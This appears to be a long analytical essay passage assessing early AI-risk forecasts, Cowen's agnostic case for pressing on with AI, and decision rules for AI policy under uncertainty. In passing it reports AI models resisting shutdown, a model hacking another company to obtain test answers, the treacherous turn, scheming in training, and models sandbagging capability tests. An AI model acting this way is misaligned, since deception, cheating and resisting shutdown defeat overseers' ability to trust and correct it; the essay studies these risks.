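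Garfinkel argues against deferring to Yudkowsky in particular. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010 at the latest. In 2001 he thought a small team at the institute could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010, and the institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, to help. In the debate with Hanson, he suggested that it might take some years to push an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold on the way to nanotechnology.

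Garfinkel admits to cherry-picking the failures and says a full survey would surely look better. Even so, these failures show a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. One critic of the post replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with better records have mostly avoided big claims. Garfinkel answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities. This seems right, and it suggests that these early texts are more useful for finding problems to investigate than for estimating odds or dates.

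Matthew Barnett, who has studied trends in AI progress, objects to Bostrom's general claim as well as the details. Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well only while it was weak, so its good behaviour could mislead people into thinking it was safe. Barnett replies that language models are general AIs that really do what people want, and that they are clearly not waiting until they are able to attack. If he is right, we have reassuring evidence that we lacked in 2014.

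Barnett is right that today's models don't look like patient schemers. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the models that resisted shutdown have weakened the claim that they do what people want. These cases don't fit the treacherous turn either. An AI hiding bad intentions until it was strong enough to win would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by hacking another company to get test answers.

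Bostrom's book describes a version of the treacherous turn that involves no pretence. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so it behaves well and gets better at it. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes into the sponsor's brain, which is now the best way to achieve the same goal. Barnett's objection doesn't apply to this version, because a model that sincerely tries to please people now could still fail in this way once it had more options.

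### Why grading is hard

Some of the early claims are almost too vague to be proved wrong. Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn suggests that a weak AI would always cooperate, but he then allows that it might malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, so that its makers put more trust in the next model. Read loosely, the idea holds whether weak AIs behave well or badly, so observing them could not refute it. It may still be useful as a warning to engineers.

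Hindsight makes old phrases seem more exact than they were. Anyone who knows about language models will recognise them in Yudkowsky's description of an AI that its makers don't understand. But a reader in 2006 might just as easily have pictured a heap of hand-written programs, which fits the phrase about accumulating algorithms better. Muehlhauser's exercise has this problem for two reasons. The incident that prompted it resembled the predictions, and Claude had learned from text written long after them.

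People also tend to remember the writers who turned out to be right. If twenty writers each answered five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them got all five right, and that person would seem prescient. The early writers on AI weren't guessing at random, but plenty of futurists in the 1990s made equally sweeping claims about nanotechnology or life extension, and hardly anyone now checks whether they were right. Yudkowsky's warning about nanotechnology had much the same form as his later one about AI.

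Most of the early claims came without probabilities. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said the basement scenario had a small chance of happening and was worth protecting against, while Yudkowsky saw very strong reason to expect something like it. Neither gave a number, so we can't say how heavily to penalize either for being wrong.

A later exchange included numerical forecasts, which can be scored against the outcome. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects AI to develop more smoothly, gave 4%. AI did it in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about four to one. This is only one result, and both had thought it unlikely. Such evidence builds up slowly: Christiano had calculated that if he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12% to each of eight independent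 events and none happened, the odds would shift in his favour by a factor of only two.

The hardest problem is that some of these theories differ only in what they predict about superintelligence. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described Christiano's story as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly, and his own as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. Until then, both would forecast mostly by extending current trends. A decade of ordinary progress may therefore do little to settle which theory is right, and better evidence could arrive too late to use.

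### A fair rule

A grader can reduce most of these problems, though not the last one, by following four steps:

1. Take the claim in the author's own words, with any conditions, and give it the meaning it would have had for a reader at the time.
2. Decide what would count as failure, and check whether the claim's conditions now hold. If they don't, the verdict is "untested", however plausible the claim seems.
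3. Compare the claim with what informed people expected without the theory, and give credit only for the difference.
4. Grade the other claims in the same text too, including those that nobody quotes any more.

The comparison in step 3 can show that an argument deserves less credit than it seemed to. The idea that an AI might resist being switched off is older than Omohundro's work. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Omohundro added a reason to expect resistance even from a machine with no fear of death. Evidence that models resist shutdown only when it interrupts a task would therefore support the theory, while evidence of resistance in general supports it only a little.

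Yudkowsky's claim about AI that nobody understands did best in the table, so it is a good one to try the rule on. The chapter calls this "one path" to catastrophe, so a reader in 2006 would have taken it as something that could easily happen, not a firm forecast. The claim would most obviously have failed if developers could explain an AI by examining its parts, as engineers can with a computer chip, Yudkowsky's own example of a design that people understand. Powerful AI now exists and developers can't explain it this way, so the claim holds.

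But it wasn't a very surprising claim. Researchers already knew that trained neural networks were hard to interpret, and evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. If a sceptic in 2006 would have given the claim a 50% chance and Yudkowsky 80% (both numbers are invented), its coming true would favour Yudkowsky by only 1.6 to one. Five years later, Yudkowsky was also expecting a small team to succeed through deep insights, which fits poorly with the idea that AI would arrive without them.

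The rest of the passage is less accurate. It describes researchers who assume that their AI will be friendly, but several leading developers publish policies about catastrophic risk and say openly that their methods might fail. The description is partly right, because they are building the systems anyway, but competition explains this at least as well as misplaced trust does. By this rule, the chapter deserves modest credit for predicting the lack of understanding, less for predicting misplaced trust, and so far none for predicting catastrophe.

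## Does radical unpredictability weaken the case for worry?

Forecasts of AI have often been wrong, and most of the early general arguments about it have had mixed results or remain untested. This record lends some appeal to radical agnosticism, the view that people can't predict the long-run effects of AI well enough to support any particular forecast. The view might seem to count equally against predictions of disaster and of paradise, but the economist Tyler Cowen, who defends it, concludes from it that AI development should go ahead.

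### Cowen's argument

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen reasons roughly as follows:

1. Hardly anyone alive today has lived through truly radical technological change, and AI will bring it.
2. Nobody has been good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of such changes. When printing began, no one had any real idea what it would lead to.
3. Every specific story about AI's future is therefore unlikely, including those in which it destroys humanity.
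4. The calm period is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
5. AI offers immense benefits, so we should "take the plunge".

Cowen supports alignment work and has funded some of it, but he objects to people arguing themselves into the belief that disaster is a major concern. One sentence is enough to describe a disaster, but describing how a transformed society would hold together takes a great deal of work. Cowen therefore expects people who reason about the future from scratch to become more pessimistic the longer they continue.

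The second premise is true of details. No printer in the 1450s could have foreseen Mao's Little Red Book, which Cowen counts among the harms of the printing press. But people have sometimes foreseen the general type of danger. In June 1945, a committee of scientists under James Franck warned the US government that using the atomic bomb would start an arms race and that other countries could catch up within years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The committee could give this warning without being able to predict the Cuban missile crisis. An engineer can likewise say that a reactor design may melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. Some worries about AI are engineering worries of this kind.

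Ignorance alone would be a poor reason to go ahead with AI, but Cowen has a better one. He imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that American dominance, which has kept Americans fairly safe for most of living memory, is under strain with or without AI. A country that rejects AI will still face upheaval and may get nothing in return, whereas AI could help with other threats to humanity. If the United States waits, China may determine what AI is like, and Cowen sees no prospect of an international agreement.

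Failed prophecies strengthen this case. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky's early warning about nanotechnology did not come true either. A society that obeyed every such warning would give up a great deal for nothing. However, if a prophecy of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that such prophecies have failed. Failed predictions of famine are better evidence about doomsayers, because people would have survived to record the famines.

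### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Not knowing whether something is safe is no reason to think it is. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be comforted by having no idea what to expect.

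Alexander looks for a missing premise that would make Cowen's argument work. One candidate is that extinction-level disasters are so rare that we should assume a low risk until somebody proves otherwise. But how rare they are depends on the comparison. One could count about a hundred major inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, or about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which died out every time. (The second count is a loose account of human evolution.) Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of times something happened and divides by the number of chances plus two. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successor species.

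Extinction could have a substantial chance even if there are so many possible futures that each has only a small one, because "AI destroys humanity" describes a whole class of futures. If there were a hundred possible futures with a 1% chance each, and 30 of them ended in extinction, extinction would have a 30% chance. Alexander also argues that inventing dozens of harmless reasons for the starship's visit would not make it any safer. The stories aren't equally likely or equally detailed.

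Alexander also rejects the idea that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it exists. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These arguments show that an unpredictable outcome isn't necessarily unlikely. But Alexander never discusses Cowen's strongest point, that staying put is impossible. If both choices are dangerous, showing that one is dangerous doesn't settle which to take.

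Cowen's point does need a comparison of risks, though. Suppose other causes have a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that AI would remove those risks but would itself have a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting ten years gives about 91% if safety research lowers the risk from AI to 7% by then, and about 89% if research lowers it only to 9%. Waiting improves the chance of survival if it brings the risk from AI below about 8.2%. These numbers are invented and leave out the benefits people would miss while they waited, but anyone who says that waiting is worse needs estimates of this kind.

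A thorough agnostic can't claim that AI will reduce other risks or prolong American dominance. Those are predictions about the longer-term effects of a radical technology, and Cowen says nobody can make such predictions. His argument is much stronger as an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, but then it no longer relies on unpredictability, and it must also include estimates of the danger from AI.

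### Equal odds

Both sides might hope to avoid such estimates by treating all the possibilities alike. Alexander writes that people who are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it 50%. That may do for a single meaningless sentence. But AI can't kill everyone, make everyone rich and leave life much as it was, so these three outcomes can't each have a probability of 50%. (Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, a figure he reached by thinking about AI rather than by applying this rule.)

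The probability we get from assigning equal odds also depends on how we list the outcomes, as it did for automated research in 2027. If we divide the future into "good" and "bad" and give each the same odds, bad gets 1/2. An optimist who divides good into nine kinds and gives all ten cases the same odds gets 1/10 for bad, and a pessimist who divides bad into nine kinds instead gets 9/10, though neither has learned anything about AI.

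Even geometry doesn't always provide a natural way to divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone says how the line is drawn. Similarly, to assign probabilities to an AI's goals, we would need to know how training produces them.

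Some pessimists have relied on counting too. In a report on "scheming" AIs, which feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith argued that there are "more" possible schemers than honest AIs, because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal while an honest AI needs fairly specific ones. Carlsmith took this as some reason to expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems possible with pairs of numbers of up to four digits. Nearly all the possible rules that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers elsewhere, so by counting we should expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

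This is a good reason not to treat training as a random draw, but a weaker reason to be confident that training won't produce schemers. Before anyone had tested whether neural networks could learn addition, someone who knew nothing about them would have been sensible to take seriously the possibility that they would fail. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with an AI strong enough to take control.

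### Popper on future knowledge

Cowen says that at some point one's inner "Popperian" has to take over. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, and *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version of the argument in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anybody who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He thought this limit applied to machines too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts it, no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

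The argument from radical unpredictability works much better against predictions of what people will discover than against predictions of what will follow from those discoveries. A bank manager can predict that thieves with enough time will open the safe, without knowing how. The growth of knowledge also has causes, such as money. Scaling laws let developers predict the next language model's training loss fairly well, even though nobody could have written down the model itself in advance.

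Popper made an exception for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The "easy call" by Yudkowsky and Soares, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, is conditional in this way. It may be false, but Popper's argument gives no reason to think so. A forecast that someone will build a superintelligence in 2027 is much more vulnerable to his argument, since it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. So is any confident prediction that researchers will, or won't, learn how to align one in time.

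Popper's advice on policy doesn't obviously favour Cowen either. Because people can't know what they will learn later, Popper wanted governments to pursue one specific aim at a time, watch for unintended harm and correct it. Going ahead with AI development fits badly with that approach if some possible mistakes are irreversible. So does a permanent worldwide ban on AI, since it would require the kind of large-scale social planning that Popper distrusted.

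### Probabilities too weak for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both Princeton researchers, make a narrower argument than Cowen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments restricting AI on the basis of an estimated chance of extinction, such as 10%. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and think that forecasts of nearer milestones can help governments.

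Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to apply a theory to past cases, as astronomers do when they estimate how often huge asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

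Track records don't settle whom to trust. A forecaster who ignores rare disasters can look good for decades, as Sempere's example of a yearly 2% risk showed. Narayanan and Kapoor find that exaggeration is also very hard to detect. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under one that squares the errors.

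Such errors could matter a great deal to a government that bases decisions on expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody should rely on these figures, but it applies to the low ones as well as the high ones. Their policy conclusion also depends on placing the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Cowen, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), similarly complains that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain risk. But everyone else could reasonably ask AI developers to justify exposing them to that risk. Governments make a company show that a nuclear reactor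 is safe before it can run one. Who should bear the burden of proof is partly a question of values, and better forecasts wouldn't answer it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim in the essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how anyone could know this if estimates of the risk are so poor. They left their argument for this claim to a later essay. They favour policies that would help at many different levels of risk.

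Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and unique events, including in policy, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Probabilities are hard to avoid altogether, because a government that spends almost nothing on preventing a possible extinction is acting as though the chance were tiny, whether or not anyone writes down a number. But people can also act sensibly without a numerical estimate. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had a plausible account of how they might create a dangerous microbe, but no reliable odds of it happening.

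### When unknown effects cancel

The unknown effects of AI may be as likely to be good as bad, in which case we can ignore them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* when this is reasonable. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom, which children they conceive, and everything those children and their descendants do. These effects don't actually cancel out. If 10,000 of them each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

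The unknown effects of helping an old lady cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it is right to give the two stories equal odds because they match exactly. The unknown effects then give no reason either to help or not to.

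With complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are arguments on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives is good, but it also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does harm and that it does good. Because these arguments are of different kinds, treating them as equal would be a guess.

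Deciding whether to slow AI down is a case of the second kind. Slowing it would give safety researchers more time, but it would also prolong the period in which people face pandemics and wars without AI's help, and could let a less careful developer take the lead. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so neither Cowen's case for going ahead nor the worriers' case for stopping can assume that they cancel out. Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If that is right, cluelessness affects decisions about charity and everyday kindness as well as AI.

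### Whether a mechanism breaks the symmetry

Unlike counting possible outcomes, an argument about mechanisms gives a reason to treat some outcomes differently from others. An AI that plans ahead usually has some reason to keep running, and there is no equally good argument that most goals give it a reason to shut down. Similarly, a close rival makes it harder to be cautious, and there is no equally general argument that it makes caution easier. These claims describe systematic tendencies towards trouble, so they don't cancel out the way equally plausible stories with opposite outcomes do.

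How much these mechanisms should change anyone's estimate is a separate question. Suppose mechanisms like these make each bad outcome three times as likely as each good one, when the two would otherwise be equally likely. The table shows the chance of a bad outcome before and after this adjustment.

| How the future is divided | Equal odds | With the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| One good outcome, one bad | 50% | 75% |
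| Nine good, one bad | 10% | 25% |
| One good, nine bad | 90% | 96% |

The chance rises in every row. But the result still depends heavily on the starting point, and the factor of three is made up.

Some mechanisms also favour good outcomes. Developers train AIs to do what people want, customers abandon products that misbehave, and engineers fix faults. In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader insists that however we divide up the possible AI minds, those that care about people will be rare unless somebody adds very specific information. The author replies that of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals commonly have legs, because natural selection favours them. Training is also a selection process, and it adds specific information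 about what people want. Nobody knows how hard it is to make "doesn't kill us" as common among trained AIs as legs are among clever animals.

Cowen is wrong to call disaster just one more distant possibility, because there are specific reasons to expect AIs to resist control and developers to cut corners. Some of the predicted behaviour has appeared in tests and in company policies. But these reasons don't show that disaster is likely, because nobody has weighed them against the reasons to doubt it.

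### Long arguments and missing critics

Cowen mocks nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts. David Hume also advised against connecting too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Uncertainty compounds with each step, and the concepts may also not fit actual AI systems. Much of the vocabulary in arguments about AI, such as "final goals" and "utility functions", was in use before anyone had built a large language model.

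You can allow for this by asking what you would believe if the argument turned out to be useless. Suppose an argument gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, but there is only a 40% chance that its concepts fit real AIs, and otherwise you would put the risk at 5%. Your overall estimate should be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5%, or 35%, which is less than half the original figure but far from negligible. The same caution can raise a low estimate. If a reassuring argument puts the risk at 1% but has only a 60% chance of being sound, and you would otherwise put the risk at 20%, your overall estimate should be 8.6%. Distrust of long arguments is therefore a reason for less extreme estimates, and it favours Cowen's view only if your estimate without any argument is low.

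Selection also biases which arguments get developed. People who find the danger from AI plausible may spend years refining the case for it, while those who find it silly mostly work on other things. Suppose there are 20 good arguments to find on each side, and the worried have found 15 while the sceptics have found five. A newcomer will think the worried have the stronger case, when they have only searched harder. Christian theologians, Marxists and libertarians can all sincerely feel that their critics never engage with their best arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, since people who already worry about AI may be more drawn to forecasting.

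This is a good reason not to be impressed by the number of arguments, or by how many people in the field accept them. It is a much weaker objection to any one argument, because a reader can check it. The imbalance has also probably shrunk. Philosophers such as Thorstad and Gallow have worked hard on the case against instrumental convergence, and AI companies have plenty of money to answer critics. Selection can also affect which experiments researchers run and publish, but much less when they report how often a model behaved well, as several of the shutdown and shortcut studies did.

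Garfinkel points out a selection effect: people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. It can be reasonable to give a newly raised danger something like a 10% chance of ending very badly by default. If closer study usually lowers such estimates, the risks that still seem the most worrying will be the ones nobody has managed to study properly, and AI may be one of them.

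That could explain some of the worry about AI, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate in advance. If 10% is the right estimate today, the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates must also be 10%. Suppose better analysis has an 80% chance of cutting the estimate to 1%. In the other 20% of cases, it would have to raise the estimate to 46% on average. Anyone who thinks such a rise is impossible should already be using an estimate well below 10%, and should be able to say why.

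## Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments and AI companies have to act before anyone settles how likely a disaster is. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing between plans, some of which use no probabilities. Suppose a government is considering three plans. It could build more capable AI as fast as possible. It could halt, and press other countries to do the same. Or it could follow an adaptive plan, deciding in advance which observations will make it change course. For example, it might keep building but commit to stopping if a certain test shows that a model has dangerous abilities.

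The government lists three futures: alignment is easy, alignment is hard, or a rival ignores the limits everyone else accepts. The table gives each plan an invented score in each future, from 0 for a catastrophe to 10 for the best possible result.

| Plan | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | Rival ignores limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing ahead | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Adaptive plan | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Halt | 3 | 9 | 1 |

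### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the plan's scores after each is multiplied by the probability of that future. If the three futures have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the rule favours the halt, which gets 7.6, over the adaptive plan with 6.1 and racing with 1.6. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, racing comes first with 8.6, ahead of the adaptive plan with 7.5 and the halt with 3.4. Two people who agree on every score in the table can therefore want opposite plans because they assign different probabilities to the futures.

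They don't always have to agree on the probabilities, though. Suppose both think there's a 20% chance that the rival will ignore limits. The adaptive plan then has the highest expected value whenever the chance of hard alignment is between 22.5% and 60%. If one person puts that chance at 25% and the other at 55%, their disagreement doesn't affect what the government should do.

The scores can matter as much as the probabilities. If racing when alignment is hard leads to human extinction, a score of 0 makes extinction only ten points worse than the best possible future. Changing that score to −100, while keeping the probabilities that favoured racing, lowers racing's expected value from 8.6 to −1.4, which is below the adaptive plan's.

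Another rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. The lowest scores are 0 for racing, 5 for the adaptive plan and 1 for the halt, so the government picks the adaptive plan. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can be far too cautious. Anyone who follows it must prefer a plan that scores 5 in every future to one that scores 4 in one future and 10 in all the others.

A less pessimistic rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score any plan would have achieved in the same future. If alignment is hard, racing scores 0 and the halt scores 9, so racing's regret is 9. The halt's largest regret is 7, when alignment is easy. The adaptive plan's largest regret is only 3, when alignment is hard, so this rule also favors the adaptive plan.

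Robust decision making is more a procedure than a formula. Planners search for the futures in which a plan fails, then revise the plan.

### Adding a future

Suppose an adviser points out that by the time a model fails the government's test, it might be too late for anyone to stop it. In this fourth future, racing and the adaptive plan both score 0 and the halt scores 9.

| Plan | Lowest score, three futures | Lowest score, four futures | Largest regret, three futures | Largest regret, four futures |
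|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing ahead | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Adaptive plan | 5 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Halt | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Adding one column has reversed both results. The halt now has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, although its own figures haven't changed.

Both rules ignore probability, so the new future would have changed the result just as much at odds of one in a million. But if the first three futures share the remaining probability equally, the halt has a higher expected value than the adaptive plan only when the chance of a late warning is above about 18%.

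A supporter of racing can use the same tactic by adding a fifth future in which only advanced AI can stop an engineered pandemic, and scoring racing 10, the adaptive plan 9 and the halt 0. Every plan now has a worst case of 0, so comparing worst cases can't separate them. The halt's largest regret rises to 10, while the largest regret for each of the other two plans stays at 9.

Planners who choose without probabilities still judge what is likely when they decide which futures to list, and leaving a future out has the same effect as treating it as impossible. Rules that rank plans by their lowest score or largest regret have one advantage over giving every future equal odds, because listing the same future twice changes neither figure.

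The list of plans can matter too. With four futures, racing and the adaptive plan have the same largest regret. But if officials dismiss the halt as politically impossible and remove it from the table, the largest regret falls to 6 for racing and 2 for the adaptive plan. Both figures fall only because the plans are no longer compared with the halt.

### Searching for failures

Lempert and colleagues, who gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty, also developed robust decision making. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts it with the usual practice of predicting the future and then acting on the prediction. That practice leads to deadlock if people can't agree on the assumptions, and to overconfidence if they agree on the wrong ones. In robust decision making, planners instead test a plan against hundreds of plausible futures:

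1. Decide what result would be acceptable.
2. Work out how the plan would do in many futures, varying the assumptions that people dispute.
3. Find out what the failures have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

In the invented example, suppose any score of 4 or more is acceptable. The adaptive plan then fails only when the warning comes too late, so the planners should work out how early it must come. Say officials test new models every six months, need two months to confirm a bad result and take four more to bring limits into force. If a danger sign appears just after a round of tests, it could be 12 months before any limits take effect. The plan works if the gap between the first sign and an unstoppable system is longer than 12 months. A gap of 24 months at today's pace would be more than enough, but if AI made research three times as fast, the gap would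 shrink to eight months and the plan would fail.

The planners could respond by testing every month, confirming results within a month and passing laws in advance so that limits take effect a month later. This would cut the delay to at most three months. Suppose the extra caution lowers the plan's score when alignment is easy, so that the revised plan scores 6, 7, 4 and 5 in the four futures. Its lowest score and largest regret are both 4, so it beats the halt by both rules.

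This plan is robust to the four futures in the table and to any gap longer than three months. Nobody has yet tested it against other changes. The obvious next test is a future in which a model becomes dangerous without any sign that officials could detect. More frequent testing wouldn't help in that case, and a 5 in the table applies only if a warning arrives.

### Rules with stated triggers

Some adaptive plans for AI already exist. Mengesha describes several companies' safety policies, including Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, in which test results trigger stricter precautions. Most of these triggers cover one company and one kind of hazard at a time. Mengesha finds no trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.

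Public rules are vaguer about what would change them. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent sets of AI rules from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that the provisions for changing them don't specify what information would prompt a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, since detailed rules that try to cover every possibility also have limits. But a rule that officials can change at any time for any reason isn't an adaptive plan, because companies and other governments can't tell what would change it.

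*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the framework, and the timing example suggests that a fixed review cycle suits slowing or continuing progress better than accelerating progress.

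Mengesha proposes that a public authority publish a set of scenarios, and that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An organisation that didn't act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. The proposal rests partly on experiments in which groups contribute money to avoid crossing a climate threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha thinks this happened because each player doubted that the others would contribute.

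All adaptive plans depend on the general claim that people can learn something useful before it is too late to act on it. They also make specific claims: that a particular test detects the danger, that the model doesn't deliberately do badly on it, and that whoever made the commitment will keep it. The last of these conflicts with another general claim, that developers give up more by being cautious when a rival is close, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause. False alarms also create pressure to relax the trigger for action, which lets harm build up unnoticed if the trigger becomes too lenient.

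### Sets of scenarios

To search for failures, planners need a varied list of futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, says the usual method is to choose a few important variables and combine their values. Three arrival dates for very powerful AI and three levels of alignment difficulty give nine scenarios. Combining the variables is useful because early arrival, for example, might be welcome if alignment is easy and disastrous if it is hard.

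The number of scenarios grows quickly as planners add variables. In one study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis reviews, the variables produced 486 combinations, too many to go through one at a time. Another study listed 14 variables, whose values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Rather than examine each one, the researchers used a computer to find four clusters using experts' forecasts. If the experts all neglect some possibility, the clusters will probably omit it too.

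The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good data, and AI becomes a collection of useful but narrow tools. In the comfortable ending, cheap models are widely used and people have time to adapt. In the other, a powerful model that anyone can download sets off a wave of automated hacking.

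The set of scenarios rests on two general claims, that AI can speed up its own development and that whoever controls the chips and models gains power over everyone who depends on them. "Plateau" also relies on a shortage of data, a collapse in investment and a timetable. The timetable has already failed, because in the scenario progress has slowed further by late 2026, whereas AI research now seems to be speeding up. It is still worth testing plans against the bad ending, because its harm doesn't require superintelligence and a government that watched only for signs of superintelligence would miss it.

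Scenarios like these are easy to misuse as forecasts, but nothing justifies giving each of the five stories a 20% chance. Xavier notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assigned no probabilities to its own scenarios for 2030, which ranged from a slowdown to faster progress. The OECD found too little evidence to rule any of them out.

### Resilience and the reply to it

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimated chances of extinction. They recommend resilience instead, which means acting beforehand to limit the damage from shocks, including unforeseen ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They want governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out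 to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes early warning systems, reports of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for the free press. They call these "no regret" policies because they should help whatever happens with AI. The label doesn't quite fit the definition of regret used in the table, because a policy can help in every future and still leave plenty of regret if another would have helped far more. For example, better incident reports would be useful if alignment is hard, but a government that had done little else might wish it had halted AI development.

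They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people or countries can get powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and training costs keep falling. Relying on such limits also leaves everyone exposed if a model leaks or an adversary learns to train its own. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the leading models. They argue that if restrictions can delay access by only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

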